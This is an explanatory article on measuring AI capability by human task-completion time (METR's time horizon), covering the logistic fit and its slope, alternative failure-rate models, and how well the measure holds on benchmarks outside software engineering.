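# Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty for AI outside software engineering

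## What does it mean to measure a task's difficulty by human time?

Human completion time is the time a skilled person needs to finish a task to a stated standard. Since 2025, researchers have used it to track progress in artificial intelligence. They time people on a set of tasks, run AI systems on the same tasks, and calculate the human completion time at which a given system succeeds half the time. This is the system's time horizon. Headlines claiming that AI can now do a week of human work are based on this kind of calculation.

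The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, but they need not be. For example, most people need several minutes to multiply two twenty-digit numbers with pencil and paper, while a calculator does it at once. The assumption has held up fairly well on software tasks. Judging whether it also holds in mathematics, occupational work, writing, design and analysis requires knowing what the researchers did with software.

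### Why researchers wanted a common scale

The usual way to measure an AI system is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) criticizes benchmarks on several grounds. Many consist of artificial puzzles with no economic value. Test-makers often pick questions because current models get them wrong, which biases any comparison with people. Benchmarks also saturate quickly, meaning that the best systems succeed on almost every task and the test no longer separates hard tasks from easy ones. A score of 60% on one test has no fixed relation to 60% on another, so there was no good way to put GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as Claude 3.7, a 2025 model that could write working programs.

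Minutes and hours apply to both a trivial question and a day-long project, and they need no explaining. Kwa and colleagues, who did the work at METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, credit an earlier proposal by the researcher Richard Ngo for this approach. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point to a precedent in education, the Lexile Framework, which ties reading ability to a quantity that people can interpret outside the test.

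### How METR built the scale

METR put together 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were single steps of a software developer's work, each taking a person between one and thirty seconds. Ninety-seven came from a collection called HCAST and took between one minute and thirty hours. The remaining seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, were eight-hour machine-learning research problems. One three-second task was to identify which of four files was a shell script. A nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

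Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR used more than 800 of these recorded attempts, called human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human completion time was the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a single very slow worker distorts less than an ordinary average. This mean leaves out the many failed attempts. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts on the shortest tasks but in only 286 of 558 on the rest. Researchers estimated the time for the 21 tasks without a baseline.

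Kwa and colleagues ran each AI system about eight times per task and marked each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, they set the pass mark at human performance. Many tasks belonged to families of similar tasks, so they gave each task in a large family less weight.

The models succeeded less often on tasks that took humans longer, and the rest of the method builds on this relationship. The logarithm of human completion time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two is the same increase as going from four hours to eight.

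### The curve, the slope and the horizon

For each AI system METR fitted an S-shaped curve, a logistic fit, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of human completion time:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the AI system succeeds at a task, $t$ is the task's human completion time, and the function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve to the system's record of successes and failures gives the values of $h$ and $\beta$ for that system. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so $h$ is the human completion time at which the system has a 50% chance of success. This is called the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the completion time at which $p$ is 0.8 on the same curve.

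The slope, $\beta$, gets much less attention than the horizon, but it is more important for judging whether human time measures difficulty. It is easiest to understand through the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$. An 80% chance of success, for example, means odds of four to one. With human time on a base-2 logarithmic scale, as above, each doubling of human time lowers the natural logarithm of those odds by $\beta$. This multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{\beta}$, a factor called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that human time makes no difference to the chance of success.

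Two imaginary systems each have a time horizon of 60 minutes, but one has a slope of 0.6 per doubling and the other has a slope of 0.08. A fifteen-minute task is two doublings below the horizon. The log-odds of success on that task are 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for the steeper curve, which gives a 77% chance, and 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 for the flatter one, which gives 54%. The other values on the two curves are as follows.

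| Human completion time | Success, slope 0.6 per doubling | Success, slope 0.08 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 62% |
| 15 minutes | 77% | 54% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 16 hours | 8% | 42% |

The odds ratios are about 1.82 and 1.08. (Some researchers give slopes per tenfold increase in human time instead. Ten is 3.32 doublings, so the same two slopes become about 2.0 and 0.27.)

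Both systems have a one-hour horizon, which is useful to know for the one with the steep curve. A manager could give that system the fifteen-minute jobs and keep the four-hour ones. The manager learns almost nothing from the horizon of the system with the flat curve, because that system succeeds about half the time on both fifteen-minute and half-day jobs. The 80% horizon is about 12 minutes for the steep curve, but about a fiftieth of a second for the flat one, which isn't the length of any task.

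A horizon should therefore be reported with the slope of its success curve. Nguyen and Fithian formally define the horizon as the inverse of that curve, and their definition assumes that success strictly falls as human time rises. The flatter the curve, the less sense it makes to invert it. The curve is far from flat in METR's original software data. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which on a logistic curve corresponds to a slope of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 per doubling. Slopes vary a good deal more in fits outside software.

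### Difficult for whom?

A task's difficulty depends on who is attempting it, so a task that takes people eight hours isn't necessarily harder for an AI system than one that takes them eight minutes. *When AI Difficulty is Easy*, by Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues, defines the quality of a difficulty measure relative to a population of solvers. A measure is good to the extent that a solver drawn at random from that population does better on whichever of two randomly drawn tasks the measure rates as easier. The population can be people or AI systems, so the definition covers difficulty for either. Tasks may rank in the same order for both, but that has to be tested.

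A task's difficulty for AI is how often a stated set of AI systems fails it. The set has to be stated because difficulty depends on which systems it includes. Some tasks that every 2019 model failed are routine for 2026 models.

Human completion time measures how long a task takes people, which differs from how difficult it is for them if difficulty means the rate at which they fail. Almost anyone can copy out a long register, though it takes hours. A good riddle defeats most people, but those who solve it may need only a minute. METR uses the time taken by people who succeeded to stand for the failure rate of machines, which requires two inferences, one from time to failure rate and one from people to machines.

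Martínez-Plumed and colleagues describe the more orthodox approach, item response theory, which infers the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers together from a table of successes and failures. In its common two-parameter form the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task and $a$ its discrimination, meaning how sharply the task separates strong test-takers from weak ones. METR's curve has the same shape. The change is that the logarithm of human time goes in where $b$ would be, and the steepness belongs to the AI system, where the two-parameter form attaches it to the task. This buys a lot. Ability comes out in hours, and a new task can have a difficulty rating before any AI has tried it. The cost is that $b$ reflects difficulty for AI by construction, whereas human time reflects it only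 if the two happen to go together.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether software tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI, using the results of 26 AI systems on METR's later suite of 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from these results. They also estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, where METR had assumed a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Over the whole range, human time is a good guide to difficulty, and the relation is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take humans 25 minutes were scarcely harder for these systems than tasks that take 3 minutes. An AI system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore achieved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grow tenfold.

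Individual tasks also scatter widely around the curve. METR's web page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate at two hours therefore mostly reflects the mix of tasks, and human time does little to predict whether the model will succeed on a particular two-hour task.

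### What a time horizon is not

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review found readers often misinterpreted METR's original chart. A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, but the most common mistake is to read it as how long the AI works unattended. METR explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps and look fewer things up.

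Repeating a task does not make it a longer task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR uses "long task" to mean work whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI could take over, and an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do an employee's working day. One reason, according to METR, is that the people it timed lacked background on each task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, whereas most employees know their project well. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Another reason is that METR's tasks are unusually clean, with complete instructions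 and results that a computer can score, while ordinary jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks, even among tasks that took humans equally long, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and clean tasks.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable work would "range over several orders of magnitude". A system with a ten-hour horizon in programming might therefore have a ten-minute horizon in another domain. That would leave the scale intact, since the same sort of curve would just sit further to the left. METR's warning doesn't cover domains where the slope is close to zero. Such a domain would undermine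 the scale, because a ten-minute horizon there would mean as little as the 60-minute horizon of the flat curve above.

### METR's latest figures

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and it had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The tasks soon became too easy for the newest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. A few weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking that number literally, because the confidence interval stretched from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because finding the point where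 a system fails half the time requires tasks that it fails, and the suite had few left.

By May, METR was labelling every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

The current figures come from METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a new suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on coverage in The Information. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

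The update also included a few tasks that require judgment and can't be graded by computer. In one, models had to design tests of AI that METR's staff could use in their own research. The staff found none of the designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

A figure like "a working week" is less certain than the trend it belongs to. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

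## Why would longer tasks be harder for AI, and when would they not be?

AI systems fail more often on longer software tasks. Whether the same is true of longer legal or design work depends on why the longer software tasks are harder. The usual explanation is that a longer task has more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong.

### A chain of steps

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, an AI system gets each one right with probability $q$, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of finishing the task is then

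$$P = q^n$$

If $q$ is 0.99, the system succeeds 90% of the time on a 10-step task but only 37% of the time on a 100-step task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same reasoning to calculate the longest task a system can finish at a given success rate $s$, which is $\ln s / \ln q$ steps. For a 50% success rate, this horizon is 69 steps when step accuracy is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the horizon ten times longer, so horizons can grow quickly even while scores on short questions barely change.

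The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that the system never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments contradicted them.

### Ord's half-life

The formula counts steps, whereas METR's scale counts human minutes. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connected the two. He proposed that an AI agent, meaning a system that works through a task by taking actions, has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the result is an exponential curve:

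$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $t$ is the human completion time and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, which on this account is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The calculation doesn't depend on how a task is divided into steps, because an hour-long task carries the same risk of failure as six ten-minute subtasks in a row.

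Unlike METR's logistic fit, Ord's curve has no separate slope to estimate, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or about a third, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, though, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizons, so the real curves are flatter than Ord's.

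The exponential fits people even less well. They succeeded about half the time on METR's 90-minute tasks, which under the exponential implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

### Which curve fits better?

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change with length:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

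If $k$ is 1, this is Ord's exponential. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate per human minute falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found that $k$ was below 1 for every AI system, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate less than two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

The three curves compare as follows when all have the same 50% horizon.

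| Human completion time | Exponential | Weibull, $k$ = 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 of the horizon | 96% | 88% | 92% |
| 1/4 of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 16 times the horizon | 0.002% | 3% | 8% |

The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well. In Hamilton's comparison, each did better for seven AI systems, with the logistic slightly ahead overall. METR (2026) then tested about a dozen methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system predicted best, and the Weibull and the ordinary logistic did about as well as each other. The choice of curve matters a great deal for high reliability. By Ord's calculation, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull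 as under the logistic.

Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the slope. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the fitted curve became much steeper. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its record had improved.

A chain of steps can produce these flatter curves too. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec multiplies the chances of doing each step well enough given the steps before it. He assumes that the negative logarithm of this product grows roughly as a power of the task's length. A power of 1 gives Ord's curve, and a lower power gives the Weibull shape. The model explained why METR's curve was wrong in similar ways for certain AI systems, but not why certain groups of tasks were all harder or all easier than their length would suggest.

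### Does an agent get safer as it goes on?

Hamilton read the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work, so that an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. But the same curve can appear if some tasks have higher failure rates than others, even if the rate never changes within any task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of ten hours. Agents would then lose 28% of their successes between very short tasks and one-hour tasks, but only 7% between ten-hour and eleven-hour tasks, because nearly all the successes at ten hours come from the easier kind of task.

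Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues' figures meet that condition. Success curves therefore can't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Zhao also found no evidence of this in repeated runs of the same tasks.

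Repeated runs cast doubt on the idea that failures are random slips. If they were, a system would often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This fits better with a different reading of $q$, which could be the share of steps in a field that the system can do at all. A long task is then harder because it is more likely to include a step that the system can't do, and trying again won't help much.

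### What the chain takes for granted

On either reading, human completion time predicts AI failure only if four conditions hold. Tasks that take people longer must also have more steps for the AI. The result must depend on every step. Errors must go uncorrected. The steps in long tasks must be about as hard for the AI as the steps in short ones. Each condition holds for some kinds of work but not others, as four invented cases illustrate.

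#### A long document with one short question

Tasks that take humans longer may be barely harder for AI when the extra time is spent reading. A lawyer might need four hours to find out whether a tenant may sublet under a 300-page lease, but only eight minutes with a ten-page lease. Nearly all of the difference is reading, which an AI system does in seconds. In both cases the AI has to find one clause and interpret it correctly, so its chance of success may be almost the same. The extra human time doesn't reflect more steps at which the AI could fail. METR found something similar with questions about videos, where human time was only weakly related to AI success.

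Long inputs do reduce accuracy somewhat. Zhao gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of 24 simple arithmetic steps, and then the same chain extended to 48. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (units of text). The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b fell by 32 percentage points when Zhao extended a 48-step chain to 96. Larger models may be less affected. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, models with more than 200 billion parameters remained almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns, as long as the record of earlier turns contained no mistakes.

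#### A long job of independent parts

Suppose a clerk sorts 500 customer letters by subject at a minute each, which takes a little over eight hours. If an AI system sorts each letter correctly 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect batch is 0.7%. But few employers would insist on perfection, and if up to ten mistakes are acceptable, the system delivers an acceptable batch almost 99% of the time. The chain formula applies only if one wrong letter makes the whole batch a failure. METR wouldn't count the batch as a long task in either case, since its time horizon refers to serial labor.

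Putting independent parts into a single prompt can still make them harder. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and asked several at once. With ten difficult science questions in one prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. The models wrote less reasoning per question, and each of ten questions typically got about 29% of the reasoning it would have got alone. Accuracy didn't fall on questions that needed little reasoning, and for the others the remedy is to ask them separately or in smaller batches.

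#### A job whose errors get fixed

An AI system reconciles a company's accounts for the year, and whenever its totals disagree with the bank statements it goes back and looks for the mistake. If it finds and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance of success becomes

$$P = \big[1-(1-q)(1-r)\big]^n$$

If $q$ is 0.99 and a task has 100 steps, repairing nine in ten errors raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%. If the system repaired every error, the task's length would not affect the chance of success.

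Current agents often fail to recover from their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with people marking the first mistake in each. Agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and in 38.5% of those runs they never detected it. A wrong step also made the next step 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Sinha and colleagues had found a milder form of this effect in a task that only required keeping a running total. When they planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models that answered without first reasoning made more errors, but reasoning models were unaffected.

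Agents' recovery from mistakes depended heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the environment exposed the errors. Agents do poorly when no error message appears. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that six models working across several computer applications detected 20% to 38% of their errors unprompted, on average 9 to 42 steps late. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, most agents eventually got past explicit errors but lost track of details when nothing signaled a problem.

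If correcting errors were all that mattered, longer tasks should reduce AI performance more in much professional work than in programming, because a program with a bug often crashes, while a report that misreads a contract on page 3 looks no different from a correct one.

#### A problem that turns on one idea

Some problems are mostly routine once a person has seen the trick. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the AI finds the necessary idea, and let the routine work have a half-life of $H$. Then

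$$P(t) = \pi \cdot 2^{-t/H}$$

Suppose $H$ is 16 hours. If the problems don't need an idea, success falls from 99% on fifteen-minute problems to 84% on four-hour ones, a slope of about 0.71 per doubling of human time. If every problem also needs an idea that the AI finds half the time, success falls from 49% to 42%, and the slope is about 0.07 per doubling. The routine work is as risky as before, but most failures now come from missing the idea, and the chance of missing it doesn't depend on the problem's length. A fitted curve would be nearly flat, so its 50% horizon would mean very little.

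This result depends on $\pi$ being the same for short and long problems, which it may not be. People spend much of their time on such a problem looking for the idea, so a long completion time may indicate an idea that is hard to find. If the same ideas are hard for AI systems to find, $\pi$ will fall as human time rises. If it dropped from 0.8 on the fifteen-minute problems to 0.2 on the four-hour ones, the slope would be about 0.73 per doubling, as steep as for routine work alone. Human time would then be a good measure of difficulty, even though the number of steps had little effect on difficulty.

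## How strong is the link on tests outside software?

Test results can partly show whether longer tasks are harder for AI in a given field. Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng made the first systematic check in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025. They chose nine existing benchmarks, in fields from contest mathematics to driving, for which they could estimate how long the tasks take people and many AI systems had public scores. They fitted the curve used for software tasks to those scores and, where the data allowed, measured how steep it was.

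### How METR fitted the curves

The curve is the one METR used for software, with an allowance for lucky guesses:

$$p = c + (1-c)\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the chance of guessing the right answer. It is 1/4 for a question with four options and zero for a free-form answer. On the AIME, an American school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it is 1/1000. On some benchmarks METR also lengthened the human times to allow for people who failed, so a ten-minute task that only half of people complete would count as twenty minutes.

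METR had the result of every attempt in its software study, but most leaderboards publish only one percentage for a whole benchmark, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$. Suppose half the problems on a test take people 4 minutes, the other half take 64 minutes, and a model solves 60% overall. The model's horizon is about 31 minutes if the slope is 0.6 per doubling, but more than four and a half hours if the slope is 0.1.

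Where METR had only a total score, it assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its software tasks, and searched for the horizon that would reproduce the score. (The software average is probably a little higher, because an error in the fitting code made all the software curves slightly too shallow until March 2026, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).) When METR tried the shortcut on its own software data, the horizons were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two. This supports the shortcut only for tests whose slope is near 0.6. On LiveCodeBench, where the slope is much steeper, the shortcut greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini.

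The table lists the main benchmarks outside ordinary software engineering. METR could measure the slope on only four of them, and an assumed slope can't be evidence for the link.

| Benchmark | Content | What stood for human time | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | A typical time for each difficulty label | Measured |
| Mock AIME | School mathematics contest | The question's place in the exam | Measured |
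| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Times from two experts | Measured |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | The length of the video | Measured |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's own times on a sample | Assumed |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | The length of human demonstrations | Assumed |
| WebArena | Operating websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks | Assumed |
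| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance, at assumed speeds | Not needed |

For Tesla's driving software, METR took the average distance between required driver takeovers and assumed a constant failure rate, as in Ord's half-life model. This method also assumes that longer drives are harder.

METR also left a benchmark out of its main results if more than half of the AI systems on it had a slope below 0.25 per doubling, because it considered the link too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by 1.28, compared with 1.82 at the software slope. A system with that slope and a one-hour horizon would succeed on 62% of fifteen-minute tasks and 38% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be 77 seconds. The exact cut-off is a judgment call, but at this slope a horizon is already a poor guide to what a system can do.

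### Contest problems

LiveCodeBench had the steepest slope. METR had assumed that hard problems there take people five times as long as easy ones, and it calculated that the ratio would have to be about 40 for the slope to match the one for software tasks. Together these figures imply a slope of roughly 1.4 per doubling of human time, which means the odds of failure roughly quadruple with each doubling.

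This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because LiveCodeBench is itself a programming test and partly because nobody timed people on the individual problems. Kwa assigned about 8 minutes to problems labelled easy, 20 to medium and 40 to hard, based on how long similar problems had taken during practice for job interviews. The fit therefore shows that AI systems fail more often on problems that the contest sites label as hard, which links AI difficulty to human difficulty but not to measured human time. METR itself suspects that the hard problems are harder in ways other than length. For example, they may require ideas that are hard for both people and AI systems to find.

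The slope was similar for weak and strong models on the mock AIME, as it was on LiveCodeBench and METR's software tasks. This is a good sign because it means the scale doesn't change as models improve. But Kwa inferred the AIME times from the order of the questions, so this result, too, mostly reflects how hard people judge the questions to be.

### Science questions, and what happens at saturation

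GPQA Diamond is a more direct test because its human times come from experts who worked on the questions. Human time appeared to predict failure well for GPT-4 Turbo, a fairly weak model on this test, but hardly at all for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best models did about as well on the questions that took experts the longest as on those that took the least time. METR warns that the benchmark has few questions and a narrow range of times, so the relationship is noisy for every model.

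The slope could disappear because length no longer affects how often strong models fail, but a few faulty questions would have the same effect. Suppose a test has questions of 10 to 80 minutes, and the true slope is 0.6. A model fails 2% of the ten-minute questions and therefore 11% of the eighty-minute ones. If 5% of the questions at every length have a wrong answer key, the measured failure rates become 7% and 15%, and the measured slope falls to 0.30. A better model with the same true slope that fails only 0.5% of the sound ten-minute questions would have measured failure rates of 5.5% and 7.8%, and a measured slope of 0.13. Most of its failures come from the faulty questions, which are equally common at all lengths.

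METR raised this possibility for o3-mini, an OpenAI model with a long horizon and a low slope on GPQA Diamond, but did not test it. METR also removed systems with slopes below 0.25 from its charts. On GPQA Diamond these were mainly the strongest systems, so the charted trend leaves out the systems for which the link had failed.

A narrow range of times can hide the link even without saturation. METR's software tasks span nearly 17 doublings of human time. With a slope of 0.6, success goes from almost certain to almost impossible over that range, so human time must account for much of the variation. A fivefold range is only 2.3 doublings, and with the same slope, success falls from about 67% to 33%. On a small set of questions, ordinary scatter can hide a difference of that size.

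Software tasks would probably fail METR's own test if they all took between 2 and 30 minutes, because Nguyen and Fithian found the relation nearly flat in that range. A flat slope on a test that covers only a short range of completion times, like GPQA Diamond, is therefore weak evidence against the link in science as a whole.

### Videos

The link failed most clearly on Video-MME. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical lengths in the two groups are one minute and 45 minutes, the slope is about 0.14 per doubling. By METR's extrapolation, the model would drop below 50% only on videos more than 1,000 minutes long, but the longest in the benchmark last an hour. METR therefore excluded Video-MME from its main results.

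Two other video benchmarks gave similar results. On LVBench, video length barely affected success. LongVideoBench has videos from 8 seconds to an hour long, a range of almost nine doublings. Yet GPT-4o's score was only 10% lower on the longest group than on the shortest, and models usually did worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds.

Long videos may consist mostly of footage irrelevant to the question, but that doesn't explain the weak link, at least for GPT-4o-mini. METR ran the model on all 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed to answer each one. The model's success rate fell by 0.87 percentage points for each doubling of the necessary footage. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so there may be no effect at all. Even a fall of 2.1 points would be a slope of only about 0.08, a third of METR's minimum.

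METR's preferred explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task. A question about an hour-long lecture is usually no longer than a question about a one-minute clip, and answering it may also take only two or three observations.

But a video's length isn't the time a person needs to answer a question about it. A person can skip ahead, so a question about an hour of footage may take only a few minutes. METR used video length because it couldn't find readily available human times, and it acknowledged that those times might predict failure better. Nguyen and Fithian cite the finding as a low correlation between human time and AI success, but the data show only that video length failed as a measure of difficulty.

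### Freelance jobs

Price also failed as a substitute for human time on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs that lists what each job paid. METR reports that the success of o1, an OpenAI model, was not significantly related to price, although one would expect better-paid jobs to take longer and be harder for AI.

The result surprised METR, because these jobs require much the same skills as software tasks for which human time is a good measure of difficulty. METR didn't offer an explanation. The most likely explanation is that price is a poor measure of hours, since a client may pay more for a job that is urgent or attracts few bidders. Freelance jobs may also differ from METR's tasks in some way that weakens the link between human time and difficulty. Only human times for the same jobs could distinguish between these explanations. For now, METR considers a "task value horizon"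 meaningless and recommends reporting the share of the money that a model earns, or its average score.

### METR's conclusion

METR concluded that its software results were not an outlier. On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, it found horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes that doubled every two to six months, and progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any field it examined. However, METR says human time "must strongly predict" difficulty for AI for the model to be valid. Where it doesn't, METR suggests using percentage scores, or measuring how fast AI works or how much it speeds people up.

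The condition has less support than the trend. Outside programming, METR measured slopes on only three of the tests in the table. Of these, only the mock AIME showed the link for both strong and weak models. METR assumed the slope for computer use, even though misplaced mouse clicks caused many of the failures on OSWorld.

METR also notes that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are cheap to run and score, which makes the tasks easy to train on, and that almost no benchmarks test the skills of managers or nurses. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026) later examined tasks from ordinary occupations and found that human time predicted AI success only weakly.

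### Later studies in cybersecurity and robotics

Researchers have repeated METR's exercise most often in cybersecurity, a close relative of software engineering. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, fitted curves to 552 tasks that would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. Unusually, Peters reported how well the curves fit, using McFadden's pseudo-R²:

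$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{curve}}}{\ln L_{\text{constant}}}$$

The two likelihoods, $L$, measure how well a model's successes and failures are predicted by the curve and by its average success rate alone. The result is 0 if human time adds nothing and 1 if it predicts every attempt perfectly. Peters obtained values between 0.25 and 0.40, which usually count as a good fit. (They aren't comparable with the 80% that METR reported for software, which refers to success rates averaged over many models.)

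Much of the fit may come from how Peters assembled the tasks. Of the 552 tasks, 362 were command-line exercises, none longer than four minutes. Peters acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that all of the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. A curve fitted across both kinds partly measures the difference between writing a command and breaking into a system. Peters did not run the two oldest models on the contest tasks and instead assumed scores of zero, which made their curves steeper. Most of the human times were estimates made with AI assistance, and each model had only one attempt per task.

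The safety research firm Lyptus Research brought in ten professional security experts for a 2026 study. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours, and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Neither figure shows how steeply success rates fell as human completion time rose.

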